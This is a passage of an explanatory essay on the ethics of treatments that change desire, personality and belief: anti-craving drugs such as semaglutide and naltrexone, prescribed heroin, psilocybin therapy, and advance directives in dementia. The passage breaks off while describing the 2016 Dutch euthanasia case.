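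Frankfurt's willing addict has a craving as strong as the unwilling addict's but is glad to have it. If it began to fade, he would try to get it back. A doctor might still offer him treatment for the sake of his liver or his children, but could not claim that it serves the desire he endorses.

The research on wanting and liking explains how a craving can persist against someone's firm judgement, but it doesn't show that the craving is foreign to him. The sight of food also makes hunger stronger, and few people regard their hunger as foreign to them.

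In *Autonomy and Addiction* (2006), Neil Levy argues that addicts' judgement often shifts along with their craving, and he questions whether they are usually at odds with themselves when they take the drug. A woman who resolves at breakfast to stay sober may sincerely think by ten at night that a drink is best for her, and regret it the next morning. On this view, addiction damages her autonomy by making her unable to carry out a plan over time. Robinson and Berridge similarly write that this kind of compulsion "distorts the mechanisms of choice and carries choice with it".

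If Levy is right, the woman is like the patient with bipolar disorder who endorses a different wish in each mood, and her doctor needs a reason other than the time of day for favoring what she wants in the morning. He may have one if she returns to the same resolution after every lapse and it fits with the other things she cares about. Treatment then helps her keep to her own decisions, whether or not the craving is in some sense hers. But this reasoning does not support treating a man who has judged calmly and consistently for years that drinking is worth the harm it does him.

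In *Addiction and the Self*, Hanna Pickard, a philosopher who has also worked as a therapist, describes another kind of patient, whose drug use is part of who she is. It gives her friends, something to do all day and a way of understanding herself. She isn't necessarily a willing addict, since she may hate what the drug has done to her and still not know who she would be if she stopped.

Her attachment resembles the ego-syntonic wish to be thin, though she may fear losing a whole way of life more than losing the drug itself. A medicine could remove her craving completely but leave her with empty days and no friends, and she might start using again because of that. Her doctor can't simply say that the medicine supports her real self. She would also need help finding another life she could recognise as her own.

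### Naltrexone, semaglutide and electrodes

Naltrexone blocks the brain's opioid receptors. Heroin acts on these receptors, so a person who takes heroin while on naltrexone feels little or no effect. Alcohol acts on them indirectly, by releasing the brain's own opioids, and drinking becomes less rewarding when naltrexone blocks their effect. The drug may therefore reduce enjoyment first, and craving partly as a result.

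Semaglutide, sold as Ozempic and Wegovy, imitates the gut hormone GLP-1, which helps control blood sugar and makes people feel full. Doctors prescribe it for diabetes and obesity, and some patients noticed that they also lost interest in alcohol. According to *An interoceptive model of energy allostasis linking metabolic and mental health*, activating GLP-1 receptors in rodents reduces the burst of dopamine that alcohol and other drugs trigger but does not change the baseline level. This would fit reduced "wanting", though the few studies of reward in humans are inconclusive.

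In *GLP‐1 Receptor Agonists for Treating Alcohol Use Disorder*, Woo, Zhu and colleagues (2026) found four published trials of these drugs that measured drinking.

| Drug | Participants | Length | Result compared with placebo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Exenatide | 127 patients seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder | 26 weeks | No overall difference in heavy drinking days; fewer in a subgroup of 30 with obesity |
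| Dulaglutide | 255 people in treatment to stop smoking | 12 weeks | A larger fall in drinking, but no effect on smoking |
| Semaglutide, low dose | 48 people with alcohol use disorder who were not seeking treatment | 9 weeks | Less craving and fewer drinks on drinking days, but as many drinking days |
| Semaglutide, up to full dose | 108 patients with obesity seeking treatment for alcohol use disorder | 26 weeks | Less craving and fewer heavy drinking days |

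The smaller semaglutide trial is more interesting for Frankfurt's distinction. Hendershot, Bremmer and colleagues (2025), in *Once-Weekly Semaglutide in Adults With Alcohol Use Disorder*, excluded anyone who was trying to cut down. They offered participants their favourite drink in a laboratory before treatment and again after eight weeks. Participants could earn money by waiting up to 50 minutes, and then had two hours to drink as they liked. Those on semaglutide drank less, but they were no more likely to abstain or to wait for the money. This result rests on only 25 people. The others lacked complete data, in some cases because they chose not to drink.

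Craving also fell in the people taking semaglutide, although none of them had asked for help with their drinking. So the drug might weaken a willing addict's craving as well as it weakens an unwilling one's. Someone who takes it to lose weight may stop caring about wine without having wanted to, and the usual justification for treating craving doesn't apply to that change. She may be pleased, but her doctor should warn her that it could happen.

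In the larger trial, run in Copenhagen, Klausen, Justesen and colleagues offered all participants cognitive behavioural therapy and gave half of them semaglutide and the rest a placebo (*Once-weekly semaglutide versus placebo in patients with alcohol use disorder*, 2026). Participants wore blindfolds and listened to music while a nurse injected them, so that the click of the semaglutide pen would not reveal their group. At the start, they drank heavily (at least 60 grams of alcohol a day for men or 48 for women) on about 17 days out of 30. The share of heavy drinking days fell by 41 percentage points on semaglutide and 26 on placebo. After adjustment for earlier drinking, the difference was 13.7 points, or about four days a month. In a meta-analysis they cite, monthly naltrexone injections reduced heavy drinking by about 1.2 days a month.

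Despite the blindfolds, many participants could probably guess which treatment they were getting, because nausea affected 57% of the semaglutide group and 7% of the placebo group. A blood marker of drinking fell only in the semaglutide group, which shows that these patients really were drinking less, but it doesn't show how much of the change came from their expecting to drink less.

A press release from the US National Institutes of Health, *Adding weekly GLP-1 to cognitive behavioral therapy further reduces heavy drinking* (2026), suggests that semaglutide could help a larger share of patients than existing drugs. Doctors would need to treat 4.3 patients for one more to achieve a large reduction in drinking risk, compared with at least 7 for approved drugs. But the estimate of 4.3 has an uncertainty range of about 2 to 30, so it is too early to say that semaglutide works better.

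Surgeons who try DBS for addiction usually target the nucleus accumbens, as in the Dutch patients with OCD. They hope to weaken the response to drugs and drug cues and perhaps to restore interest in other things. In 2023 a German team led by Patrick Bach reported a trial in which 12 people with severe alcohol use disorder received six months of real or sham stimulation. The two groups did not differ significantly in continuous abstinence, the main outcome. The stimulated group had more abstinent days, less craving and less anhedonia, but these results are only suggestive because the trial was so small.

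### Whether other pleasures fade

The dopamine system that responds to alcohol also responds to food, music and company, so a drug that reduces the desire to drink might weaken other interests too. *Resolution of anhedonia-like symptoms in patients treated for obesity with tirzepatide* (Nadolsky, Kessel and colleagues, 2026) describes three women who had lost a lot of weight on the highest dose of tirzepatide, which acts on the receptors for GLP-1 and a second gut hormone.

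One of them, aged 62, no longer wanted to exercise or pursue her hobbies. Her interest revived on a lower dose, faded when she raised it again herself, and returned fully when she went down to a third of the maximum. Another woman recognised how much drive she had lost only after she stopped the drug for an operation and restarted on half the dose, which suggests that patients can easily miss this change in themselves, as they can with apathy after DBS.

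The first woman's symptoms came and went with the dose, which is unusually persuasive evidence for a case report. But everyone involved knew the dose, and the clinicians judged the symptoms from conversation, without a standard scale.

A randomised trial, however, provides evidence against a general loss of motivation. In *Semaglutide and Effort-Based Decision-Making in Major Depressive Disorder* (2026), 72 people with depression took semaglutide or placebo for 16 weeks and then chose how hard to work for money. Those on semaglutide became more willing to make an effort when the expected reward was higher. But working for money in a laboratory is not the same as looking forward to an evening with friends, and people with depression may have had more motivation to regain than other people.

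*GLP-1 and dual GIP/GLP-1 receptor agonists’ psychopharmacology and putative neuropsychiatric associated effects* (Schifano, De Luca and colleagues, 2026) reports that the FDA pooled 91 trials with 107,910 patients and found no more depression or suicidal thinking on GLP-1 drugs than on placebo. There is precedent for worrying about these effects, since the paper also notes that rimonabant, another appetite drug, left the market because of concerns about depression and suicide.

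Widespread depression now looks unlikely, but a person can lose interest in gardening without being depressed. Neither semaglutide trial in drinkers tested specifically for this loss of interest. A doctor can check for it by asking before treatment what the patient enjoys, then asking about the same activities later.

### Traits during addiction and treatment

Juchem, Bendau and colleagues (2024), in *Personality changes related to presence and treatment of substance use (disorders)*, reviewed 55 studies that measured traits more than once. Thirty-eight followed people in the general population. All ten that looked at alcohol and impulsivity found a link, and heavier drinking nearly always accompanied a rise in impulsivity. Eleven of 16 studies linked drinking to a rise in neuroticism or related traits, though the effects were small. Personality and substance use seem to affect each other,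 with slightly more evidence that personality affects later substance use than the reverse.

The other 17 studies examined treatments or prevention programmes. Neuroticism fell in all six that measured it, and in one it stayed lower for as long as 15 months after treatment. Conscientiousness rose in four of five, and the increase lasted. Extraversion and openness sometimes rose during treatment, but the gains mostly faded. Results for impulsivity were mixed.

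People's traits seem to change during treatment for addiction, mostly in ways they would probably welcome, but it is much less clear that the treatment causes the change. Only four of the 17 studies were randomised controlled trials, and the studies did not directly test whether people's traits changed because they were using less. Nearly all the treatments were talking therapies or training programmes. One exception was a clinic that combined behavioural treatment with opioid medication, where patients became more extraverted and conscientious and less neurotic. Juchem and colleagues therefore offer almost no evidence on whether an anti-craving drug changes personality by itself.

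### Consenting to prescribed heroin

Several European countries and Canada allow doctors to prescribe heroin to dependent people whom methadone has not helped. Patients usually inject it at a clinic under supervision. Louis Charland, who wanted judgments of appreciation to take emotion into account, objected to how researchers obtained consent for trials of this treatment.

*Cynthia's Dilemma*, a 2002 paper, argues that consent is valid only if the person could also refuse. It claims that people dependent on heroin have lost the ability to refuse it, and that addiction has distorted the values they would use to weigh an offer of heroin in a study. It concludes that researchers should not presume that these people have the capacity to accept such an offer.

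Bennett Foddy and Julian Savulescu replied in 2006 that addictive desires are strong but ordinary desires. Many dependent people turn down heroin when they have a good enough reason, and if a strong desire were enough to invalidate consent, hungry people could not consent to eating. Robinson and Berridge would accept that addicts can often resist, but would add that few people can resist an intense urge every time it returns. Someone joining a heroin programme, however, needs to make a sound decision only once or twice.

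A heroin user who turns down the clinic's programme will probably buy heroin on the street or go back to methadone rather than abstain. She can want heroin badly and still understand that the clinic's supply is cleaner, that she will have to attend every day, and that the programme may close. A doctor can test that understanding by assessing the same four abilities as in any other patient, preferably when the user is neither intoxicated nor in withdrawal.

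In 2013, Edmund Henden agreed with Charland's critics that heroin users can resist their desire for the drug, but he thought their circumstances might still undermine their consent. Someone who has lived for years with poverty, isolation and failed treatments may no longer believe she has any other options.

Henden's point is a good reason to discuss other treatments carefully, but not to presume that everyone with the diagnosis lacks capacity. Charland's presumption might not keep patients away from heroin anyway. If a patient lacked capacity, someone else would have to decide about her treatment in her interests, and might well choose the heroin clinic if methadone had failed repeatedly.

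### Naltrexone by court order

The bioethicist Arthur Caplan accepts the idea that addiction removes autonomy, and in *Denying Autonomy in Order to Create It* (2008) he argues that society may force an addict to take a drug such as naltrexone for a limited time if this would restore the ability to choose. He compares this to rehabilitation after a devastating injury, when staff may continue treatment for a while despite a patient's refusal because many patients later change their minds. Naltrexone suits this purpose because a slow-release injection lasts about a month, during which the person can't skip doses.

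Critics of compulsory treatment argue, for much the same reasons as Charland's critics, that many addicts can decide about treatment. If they are right, a court that overrules these addicts is taking autonomy away from people who have it. For Pickard's patients, the court would also be taking away part of their lives without offering anything to replace it. As in anorexia, a patient's later gratitude wouldn't settle whether the compulsion was justified.

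Caplan's argument also depends on an effect that naltrexone probably does not have. Naltrexone blocks heroin's effect, so taking heroin is pointless while an injection lasts, but a person may still crave it and plan to use it as soon as the injections stop. Levy's account gives Caplan some support, since a depot injection prevents a temporary lapse in judgement from undoing an earlier decision to abstain. But that reasoning applies only to people who had already made that decision, and they could ask for the injection themselves.

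Requiring defendants to take injectable naltrexone also has medical risks. Patients must stop taking opioids before the first injection or they will go into sudden withdrawal, and the drug interferes with opioid pain relief. People lose their tolerance while abstinent, so a dose of heroin they used to survive may kill them after treatment ends. Methadone and buprenorphine avoid some of these problems, and a defendant may have good reasons to prefer them.

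A court may offer treatment as an alternative to prison instead of ordering an injection outright. A defendant can make a reasoned choice between the two, but the threat of prison makes that choice poor evidence of what he wants. If the court's real aim is to prevent crime, it should justify the offer on that ground and not as a way to give the defendant autonomy.

The best evidence on whether a temporary course could have lasting effects is a 2016 trial by Joshua Lee and colleagues. They randomly assigned 308 American offenders with a history of opioid dependence, all volunteers, to six months of naltrexone injections or to the usual counselling and referrals. During treatment, 43% of the naltrexone group relapsed, compared with 64% of the comparison group. Over the whole study, the comparison group had seven overdoses and the naltrexone group had none, which is a strong argument for offering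 the injections.

But about a year after treatment ended, the two groups were equally likely to have opioid-free urine tests. If naltrexone works only while the injections continue, a court would have to keep ordering them, and Caplan could no longer defend the order as a brief loss of autonomy.

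## Psychedelic therapy and lasting changes of belief

Naltrexone stops working when the injections stop, and Joan's neurologist can turn down her stimulator. Psilocybin wears off within a day, but if it changes what a patient believes, the change may last for years, and a clinician can't undo it by lowering the dose. The patient also spends weeks afterwards making sense of the experience, usually with a therapist, so it can be hard to tell how much of a new belief came from the drug and how much from talking about it.

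### Preparation, dosing and integration

*Personality change in a trial of psilocybin therapy v. escitalopram treatment* describes a London trial in which patients with depression had 11 sessions of psychological support, starting before the first dose of psilocybin and ending three weeks after the second. One group took 25 mg of psilocybin on each of two days, three weeks apart, and listened to a preset playlist for the four to six hours the experience lasted. The comparison group took escitalopram every day and only 1 mg of psilocybin on each of the two dosing days.

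During preparation, patients get to know the people who will sit with them. *Mystical experiences occasioned by the hallucinogen psilocybin lead to increases* (MacLean, Johnson and Griffiths, 2011) describes Johns Hopkins studies in which volunteers spent at least eight hours with their monitors before the first session. During the session, the monitors encouraged them to lie on a couch with an eye mask and headphones and focus on their inner experience. In integration sessions after treatment, patients describe what they saw and felt, and the therapist helps them work out what, if anything, they should change in their lives as a result.

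### How one day could have lasting effects

One theory, the REBUS model ("relaxed beliefs under psychedelics"), is that psychedelics loosen beliefs a person normally holds too firmly. In this model, the brain interprets the world through predictions that carry different weights, and psychedelics reduce those weights for a few hours. A woman convinced that she is worthless may then feel less sure of it and be able to revise the belief.

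Zeifman, Spriggs and colleagues (2025), in *From relaxed beliefs under psychedelics (REBUS) to revised beliefs after psychedelics (REBAS)*, tested the theory that psychedelics first loosen beliefs and then leave them revised. Eleven healthy volunteers rated their confidence in beliefs they had chosen themselves. After 25 mg of psilocybin, average confidence in negative beliefs about themselves fell from 72 to 57 while the drug was active and to 50 four weeks later. The volunteers whose confidence fell most also gained most in well-being. Only the fall at four weeks was statistically significant, so the evidence is weaker for the initial loosening. Everyone had taken 1 mg a month earlier, and no separate group took only the low dose.

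Another explanation is the mystical-type experience, in which people feel at one with everything, lose track of time and sense that they have learned something true about reality. *Predictors of the Effectiveness of Psychedelics in Treating Depression* (Chmiel and Rybakowski, 2026) reviewed 48 studies and found that patients who had such experiences, or an emotional breakthrough, generally improved more. Among patients treated in Switzerland, however, feeling relaxed during the session was the best predictor of improvement, and mystical experience did not predict it. In another study, the strength of the mystical experience was unrelated to improvement after psilocybin, but people who reported more profound experiences on placebo improved more. Hope and engagement may therefore account for part of the link between mystical experience and improvement.

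The people in the room may also influence what a patient comes to believe. Psychedelics make people more suggestible, according to research cited in *Psychedelics alter metaphysical beliefs* (Timmermann, Kettner and colleagues, 2021). At Johns Hopkins, the recruitment flyers mentioned that some cultures use psilocybin sacramentally. *Long-lasting subjective effects of LSD in normal subjects* notes that in one early study the monitors also told volunteers that a session could increase their awareness and insight. The standard questionnaire for mystical experience has a religious history too, which *Secular Mysticism* traces to a 1962 experiment in which Protestant divinity students took psilocybin or placebo in a chapel basement while a sermon played.

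### Changes in personality traits

MacLean and colleagues combined data from two double-blind studies of psilocybin, with a total of 52 participants who had never taken a hallucinogen. One or two months after a high dose, their openness had risen by 2.8 points on a scale with a standard deviation of 10. The other four personality traits had not changed significantly. Openness rose by 5.7 points in the 30 people who had a "complete" mystical experience, but did not change significantly in the other 22. About 16 months after the high dose, openness in the group of 30 was still 4.2 points above its starting level. Openness normally falls by about one point a decade.

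This result made psilocybin famous as a drug that could change adult personality, but the study had limits. Everyone eventually received the high dose, so the long follow-up had no untreated group. Researchers can't randomly assign people to have a mystical experience, and those who have one may differ from those who don't in ways the study didn't measure. The volunteers were also unusual in that their openness was already well above average, and 90% of them regularly took part in religious services, prayer, meditation or similar activities.

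Later studies have not reliably repeated the finding. *Effects of Ayahuasca on Personality* notes that another research group found higher openness six months after psilocybin in a study without a placebo. In the same group's placebo-controlled trial, openness had not changed significantly after a month, and only conscientiousness had risen. *Effects of psilocybin therapy on personality structure* reports that depressed patients became more open and extraverted and less neurotic in a trial without a control group. They too had started with slightly above-average openness, perhaps because less open people seldom volunteer for such a trial.

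The London trial provides a stricter test in patients. Over six weeks, neuroticism fell by 0.63 (in the statistical model's units) in the 30 people on psilocybin and by 0.38 in the 29 on escitalopram. The difference between the groups was not significant, and among the 46 patients who replied six months later the falls were almost identical (0.47 and 0.46). Openness rose in both groups. Antidepressants are not known to raise openness, so the psychological support both groups received may have caused the rise.

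The trial was too small to rule out a real difference between the treatments. Patients' expectations also complicate the comparison. Those who expected more from escitalopram showed larger falls in neuroticism on it, while expectations of psilocybin made no detectable difference. The safest reading is that both treatments changed patients in the direction of recovery.

Studies of psilocybin in healthy people have produced conflicting results on personality. According to Jerotic (2025), in *Is there room for ethics of authenticity in psilocybin research?*, a placebo-controlled experiment by Godfrey and colleagues found that neuroticism fell and agreeableness rose after a single dose. Kerr-Gaffney, Myrtle and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of psilocybin on personality, psychiatric symptoms, and values*, randomly assigned 89 healthy volunteers to 10 mg, 25 mg or placebo and found no difference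 in any of the Big Five after 8 or 85 days.

The same volunteers did say that their values had changed. On a scale from −2 (strongly decreased) to +2 (strongly increased), those on 25 mg rated the change in their concern for others at 0.66 after 85 days, compared with 0.15 on placebo. They also reported more appreciation of life, though not more religiousness. The personality questionnaire asked people to describe themselves before and after the session, whereas the values questionnaire asked them only afterwards how much they had changed. Most volunteers could presumably tell whether they had taken psilocybin, and people who have had an extraordinary experience may expect to have changed.

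Outside the clinic, Volkmann, Seitz and colleagues (2026), in *Personality changes following first-time psychedelic use in college students in Germany*, compared 102 Berlin students who first tried a psychedelic during a one-year period with 1,066 who never did. Relative to the others, the new users' openness rose by about a fifth of a standard deviation and their conscientiousness fell by about as much. Neither result was statistically significant after adjustment for background, other drug use and the number of traits tested. The differences also looked smaller when the new users were compared with 24 students who had first tried some other illegal drug, which suggests that students may also change for other reasons in the year they start experimenting. Only 1,443 of the 9,351 students who answered the first survey answered the second.

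Psilocybin therapy probably lowers neuroticism in patients with depression, as antidepressants do. The evidence that psilocybin makes people in general more open is much weaker.

### Changes in beliefs about reality

A person can keep the same personality and still come to believe in life after death. Researchers have mostly studied beliefs about what the world is made of, such as physicalism (everything, including the mind, is physical), dualism (mind and matter are separate) and panpsychism (everything has some form of mind).

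The results depend heavily on whom researchers recruit and when they survey them. Timmermann and colleagues surveyed people before and after a psychedelic ceremony. Nayak, White and colleagues (*Psychedelic Experiences Increase Mind Perception but do not Change Atheist-Believer Status*, 2024) followed people who were already planning to take psilocybin and compared the results with an earlier survey by the same group.

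| Study | Participants | Earlier beliefs reported | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Earlier survey by Nayak's group | People who answered an advertisement about belief change | Afterwards, from memory | Non-believers fell from 36% to 13% |
| Timmermann and colleagues | People about to attend a ceremony | Beforehand | A shift away from physicalism of 0.33 standard deviations at four weeks and 0.46 at six months |
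| Nayak and colleagues | 657 people, very few of them in ceremonies | Beforehand | Non-believers 24% before and 25% two to three months later; no significant change in physicalism or dualism |

The earlier survey is the weakest evidence, because its advertisement attracted people who already thought a psychedelic had changed their beliefs. Their memories may also have exaggerated the change. They recalled attributing less consciousness to animals, plants and objects before their psychedelic experience than people in the later study reported before taking psilocybin, but the two groups gave similar ratings afterwards.

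The two studies that measured beliefs beforehand are harder to reconcile. Nayak and colleagues found little change in the proportion of believers. Most of their participants had taken psychedelics before, so any shift might already have happened, but the proportion barely changed among first-time users either. Timmermann and colleagues found larger shifts in first-time users, and greater shifts in people who had felt emotionally in tune with the rest of their group. How much that feeling mattered depended on how readily people usually went along with their peers.

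The people someone takes a psychedelic with may affect their beliefs more than the drug does. People who sign up for a ceremony may be open to its worldview, and they hear it from others while they are unusually suggestible. Nayak and colleagues found no extra change in people who took psilocybin ceremonially, but only 2 to 4% of participants took it that way, which is too few to test the idea. Neither survey had a comparison group that took nothing, and most participants in both dropped out before the end.

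Only the London trial compared belief changes in patients who were randomly assigned to treatments. Timmermann and colleagues report that physicalist beliefs weakened by 0.45 standard deviations on psilocybin and by a non-significant 0.2 on escitalopram. They also compared the two groups directly, although Nayak and colleagues say they did not. They tested only for a difference in the expected direction, and the result was barely significant; it would not have been significant in a conventional two-sided test. Patients could also tell which treatment they had received, and many would have known that people associate psychedelics with spirituality.

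Nayak and colleagues did find one change, which was that participants were more willing to attribute consciousness to animals, fungi and plants after psilocybin. Average agreement that insects are conscious rose from 0.85 to 1.38 on a scale from −3 to +3. The shift was modest, but coming to think that ants can suffer may require someone to reconsider more of their daily conduct than becoming a dualist would.

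### Consenting to a change one can't imagine

The philosopher L. A. Paul argues in *Transformative Experience* (2014) that people can't make some choices in the usual way, by imagining how each option would turn out and choosing the one they would prefer. Someone who has never had a certain kind of experience may be unable to know what it is like, and the experience may also change what she cares about. She then can't judge the outcome in advance and doesn't know whether to use her present preferences or her future ones. Paul gives the example of being offered the chance to become a vampire. Every vampire recommends it, but becoming vampires may have changed their preferences.

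Psychedelic therapy seems to fit this description, since people often say they cannot put a mystical experience into words. But a depressed patient usually wants the experience only as a means to recovery, and she can compare her chances of recovery with this and other treatments without knowing what the experience is like. Paul's problem still applies to side effects on her values and beliefs. An atheist who values seeing the world without illusions may learn that the therapy could make her religious and still not know whether she should dread that.

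William Smith and Dominic Sisti argued in 2021 that psilocybin calls for enhanced consent, a fuller discussion than doctors usually have with patients before prescribing a psychiatric drug. They said it should cover possible changes in personality and worldview as well as the strangeness of the experience. Timmermann and colleagues also think clinics may have a duty to mention changes of belief. Nayak and colleagues think the fear of religious conversion is exaggerated, but they too want patients to be told about such changes.

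One reply is that people often have children, emigrate or begin psychotherapy without knowing how it will change them. Joan, too, could not have imagined before her surgery that she would want to sing in bars. If her consent was valid, it seems inconsistent to doubt a patient's consent to psilocybin.

This reply shows that people can validly consent to a change they can't imagine, but it doesn't excuse their doctors from discussing it. Unlike parenthood, a treatment is recommended by a doctor, who owes the patient an account of its known risks. This applies to Joan's surgeon as well. The speed of the change also matters. Jerotic points out that antidepressants change people gradually, leaving them time to adjust, while psilocybin acts at once. Some people struggle afterwards with what *Navigating groundlessness*, an interview study, calls ontological shock, when an experience upsets their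 whole idea of what is real.

The warnings given in enhanced consent can also act as suggestions. Psilocybin makes patients suggestible, so a patient who has been told that many people find God under it may be more likely to do so herself. Her doctor can reduce this risk by also telling her about the null results. The doctor could also ask which convictions she would be sorry to lose and who else would be affected, such as a husband who shares her faith or her lack of it. If she is later glad of the change, that may be induced approval.

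Therapists should take similar care in what they say afterwards. The psychologist Matthew Johnson argued in 2020 that clinicians should not bring their own spiritual beliefs into treatment, and objected even to statues of the Buddha in session rooms. But a therapist who refuses to discuss what a patient saw leaves her to interpret it alone or with whatever she finds online. The philosopher Peter Sjöstedt-Hughes has proposed offering interested patients an overview of rival philosophical positions. *On the need for metaphysics in psychedelic therapy and research*, a commentary on the proposal, agrees that therapists need some way to address changes in belief. An overview that includes physicalism seems better than silence, provided the therapist doesn't hint at which position is right.

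### Comforting beliefs that may be false

A woman dying of cancer might lose her fear of death because psilocybin has convinced her that her mind will survive. If physicalism is true, the treatment has comforted her with a false belief. In *Philosophy of Psychedelics* (2021), the philosopher Chris Letheby answers this objection to psychedelic therapy while granting, for the sake of argument, that no supernatural reality exists. Letheby argues that patients benefit mainly because they come to see themselves differently, which requires no belief in a spirit world. They may even learn something true, such as that their usual sense of who they are is less fixed than it seemed.

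Letheby's reply depends on how the therapy works. In *Psychedelics, atheism, and naturalism* (2022), he considers the rival "Metaphysical Belief Theory", which holds that patients get better because they give up a purely naturalistic view of the world. Timmermann and colleagues found some support for this theory: people who moved further from physicalism also gained more in well-being. But this is a correlation, and feeling better may instead make people more hopeful about the universe.

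The later survey by Nayak's group counts against the theory. Its participants reported lasting improvements in mental health, though on average their religious and metaphysical beliefs hardly changed. The survey had no control group, so it can't show that psilocybin caused the improvements, but it suggests that people can feel better without changing their metaphysical beliefs. In the experiment by Zeifman and colleagues, the negative beliefs that weakened were about the volunteers themselves rather than metaphysics.

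Some patients will still acquire beliefs that others consider false. *A scoping review of the effects of serotonergic psychedelics* includes a randomised trial in which healthy volunteers afterwards had a stronger sense that something continues after death. Doctors cannot determine whether that is true, and they don't try to cure religious patients of the same belief. They should consider how the patient came to hold the belief and how she acts on it. If the dying woman cared all her life about facing facts, a drug-induced conviction may be a loss to her even if it comforts her. If it leads her to refuse chemotherapy she would otherwise have accepted, her doctor should ask what she now expects death to be like.

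### Approval and access in late 2026

The US FDA had not announced a decision on psilocybin by early December 2026, a month after Compass Pathways completed its application. Australia has allowed authorised psychiatrists to prescribe the drug for treatment-resistant depression since July 2023, and Swiss doctors can treat individual patients with it under exceptional permits. In Oregon, adults can take psilocybin at licensed centres without a diagnosis, supervised by trained facilitators who do not have to be doctors.

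The FDA approves drugs and does not regulate psychotherapy. It can require that someone monitor patients during a session, but it has no direct control over what a therapist tells them about God or consciousness. Even if the FDA approved a psychedelic, patients would depend largely on professional bodies and individual clinics for protection against a therapist who wanted to convert them.

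## Earlier wishes against present wishes

A patient who adopts a new faith after psilocybin therapy can usually remember what she used to believe and change her mind again. But a woman with advanced dementia may have lost the values she lived by without ever having rejected them. If she signed instructions years ago and now seems to want something else, she can't settle the conflict herself, so her doctors need a reason to follow either the instructions or what she seems to want now.

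### Dworkin's case for the earlier self

The legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin sided with the woman who signed. In *Autonomy and the Demented Self*, Dworkin (1986) asks why anyone should respect an unwise decision. One answer is that people usually know their own interests best. If that were the only reason, old instructions would carry little weight, because people are poor judges of how they will feel in situations they have never experienced. Dworkin prefers the answer that autonomy lets people shape their lives by their own convictions. Someone does this when she decides how doctors should treat her if she develops dementia, because she is deciding about her life as a whole. Dworkin calls the authority of such a decision precedent autonomy.

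Dworkin imagines a Jehovah's Witness who has signed a refusal of blood transfusions that is meant to hold even if he begs for one. If the man begs while he is of sound mind, that is a new decision, and doctors should give him the blood even if they expect him to be appalled tomorrow. But if the accident that made him need blood has also deranged him, Dworkin thinks a transfusion would violate his autonomy even if he begs for it, because he can no longer revoke his decision. His horror on recovering would matter only because it confirmed that he had not changed his mind while he could.

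Dworkin's argument applies only when the patient actually made a decision about the circumstances that have arisen, so a family's guess based on the patient's character isn't enough. Dworkin admits the result is austere. Doctors who override a directive to save a man with dementia because he pleads for his life may be acting humanely, but in Dworkin's view they are violating his autonomy.

In *Life's Dominion* (1993) Dworkin also argued from the patient's good, distinguishing experiential interests from critical ones. Experiential interests are in having pleasant experiences and avoiding unpleasant ones. Critical interests are in having what one values become a reality, such as a parent's interest in her child's success. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Advance Directives and Substitute Decision-Making* illustrates the difference with a sailor who loved his wooden boat. It makes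 sense to preserve the boat for his sake after he dies, though he will never enjoy it again. Dworkin thinks that a woman who dreaded the indignity of dementia likewise keeps a critical interest in avoiding it after she has forgotten what worried her.

Dworkin applied this to Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease whom a medical student had described as remarkably happy. He thought that if Margo had signed a directive, before she became ill, refusing life-saving treatment once she had the disease, both her autonomy and her best interests would require doctors to follow it.

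### Dresser and the patient in the room

Rebecca Dresser, an American legal scholar, objects that a decision made today can affect only the patient's present and future, so if Margo enjoys her days, it cannot help her earlier self, who would have hated them. In *Remaining True to Ourselves*, Franklin-Hall (2024) quotes an early article in which Dresser called it "nonsense" to claim that dignity and privacy affect the well-being of many patients with severe mental impairment. In *Dworkin on Dementia*, Dresser (1995) argues that doctors should sometimes disregard directives to hasten death when patients can still enjoy and take part in their lives.

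The sailor's boat is a good answer to the claim that past interests can no longer be served. It doesn't show that they should override present ones, because preserving the boat doesn't harm the dead sailor, whereas letting Margo die of a treatable infection would deprive her of all the afternoons she might have enjoyed.

Dresser also raised the possibility that severe dementia leaves literally a different person, whom the signer of an advance directive has no right to command. Dworkin believed that a person's identity survives even the worst dementia, but conceded that many of his conclusions would not hold if it did not.

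### Jaworska on people who still value

Jaworska, in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999), argues that Dworkin discounts patients' present wishes too early in the disease. Many people in the middle stages of Alzheimer's disease still have values, not just likes and dislikes. To value something, in her sense, a person must be able to give some account of why it is good and recognise that she could be wrong about it. Pride and shame are typical signs of valuing. A woman may forget what she heard an hour ago and need help to telephone her daughter, yet still think that a mother ought to keep in touch.

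Dworkin's idea of autonomy combines two abilities, holding values and acting on them in a complicated world. Dementia often destroys the ability to act on values before the ability to hold them. Jaworska thinks holding values is what matters, since carers can help patients act on them. In her view, as long as a patient can still hold values, the patient's present values take priority over the ones they have lost.

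In her later work, Jaworska considers only whether a patient can still care about things. Franklin-Hall finds an awkward consequence in this view. In his example, Ms. Bell has fairly advanced dementia and happily gives away heirlooms that she used to want to keep in the family. If she cares about other things at 85 but about nothing at 88, her old wish would stop counting at 85 and start counting again at 88, though she had not thought about it in between.

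Franklin-Hall would instead consider each lost value separately. If Ms. Bell can still understand why the heirlooms mattered to her but no longer cares about them, she has revised her view. If she can't understand why they mattered, the old value remains hers, alongside her present pleasure in giving things away. This approach works well for heirlooms, because her daughter can put some aside and let her give away the rest. A choice between life and death allows no such compromise, and Franklin-Hall deliberately leaves those cases out.

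### The Dutch euthanasia case of 2016

The Dutch euthanasia act of 2002 allows a doctor to end the life of a patient who can no longer express her will if she asked for this in writing while she was capable. Doctors seldom do so. Buijsen's *Mutatis mutandis … On Euthanasia and Advanced Dementia in the Netherlands* (2022) counts 947 reported cases of euthanasia involving dementia between 2012 and 2019, only 14 of which relied on a written directive.

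One case from 2016 went through five tribunals. The patient was a 74-year-old woman with Alzheimer's disease whose mother had spent years in a nursing home with dementia. Soon after her diagnosis she wrote that she wanted euthanasia when she could no longer live at home with her husband but was "still somewhat competent". About a year before her death, she changed this to "when I consider the time right" and added that it should happen at her request. At home she often said that she wanted to die, "but not now". She never asked her family doctor for euthanasia.

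When she entered a nursing home, her husband asked the geriatrician there to act on the directive. The geriatrician consulted two independent doctors and asked the woman several times whether she wanted to die. The woman answered that things had not got that bad yet. On the day of her death, the geriatrician secretly put a sedative in her coffee. The woman drew back when the doctor inserted the drip, and later woke and tried to sit up. Her family helped hold her down while the geriatrician gave the rest of the lethal dose.

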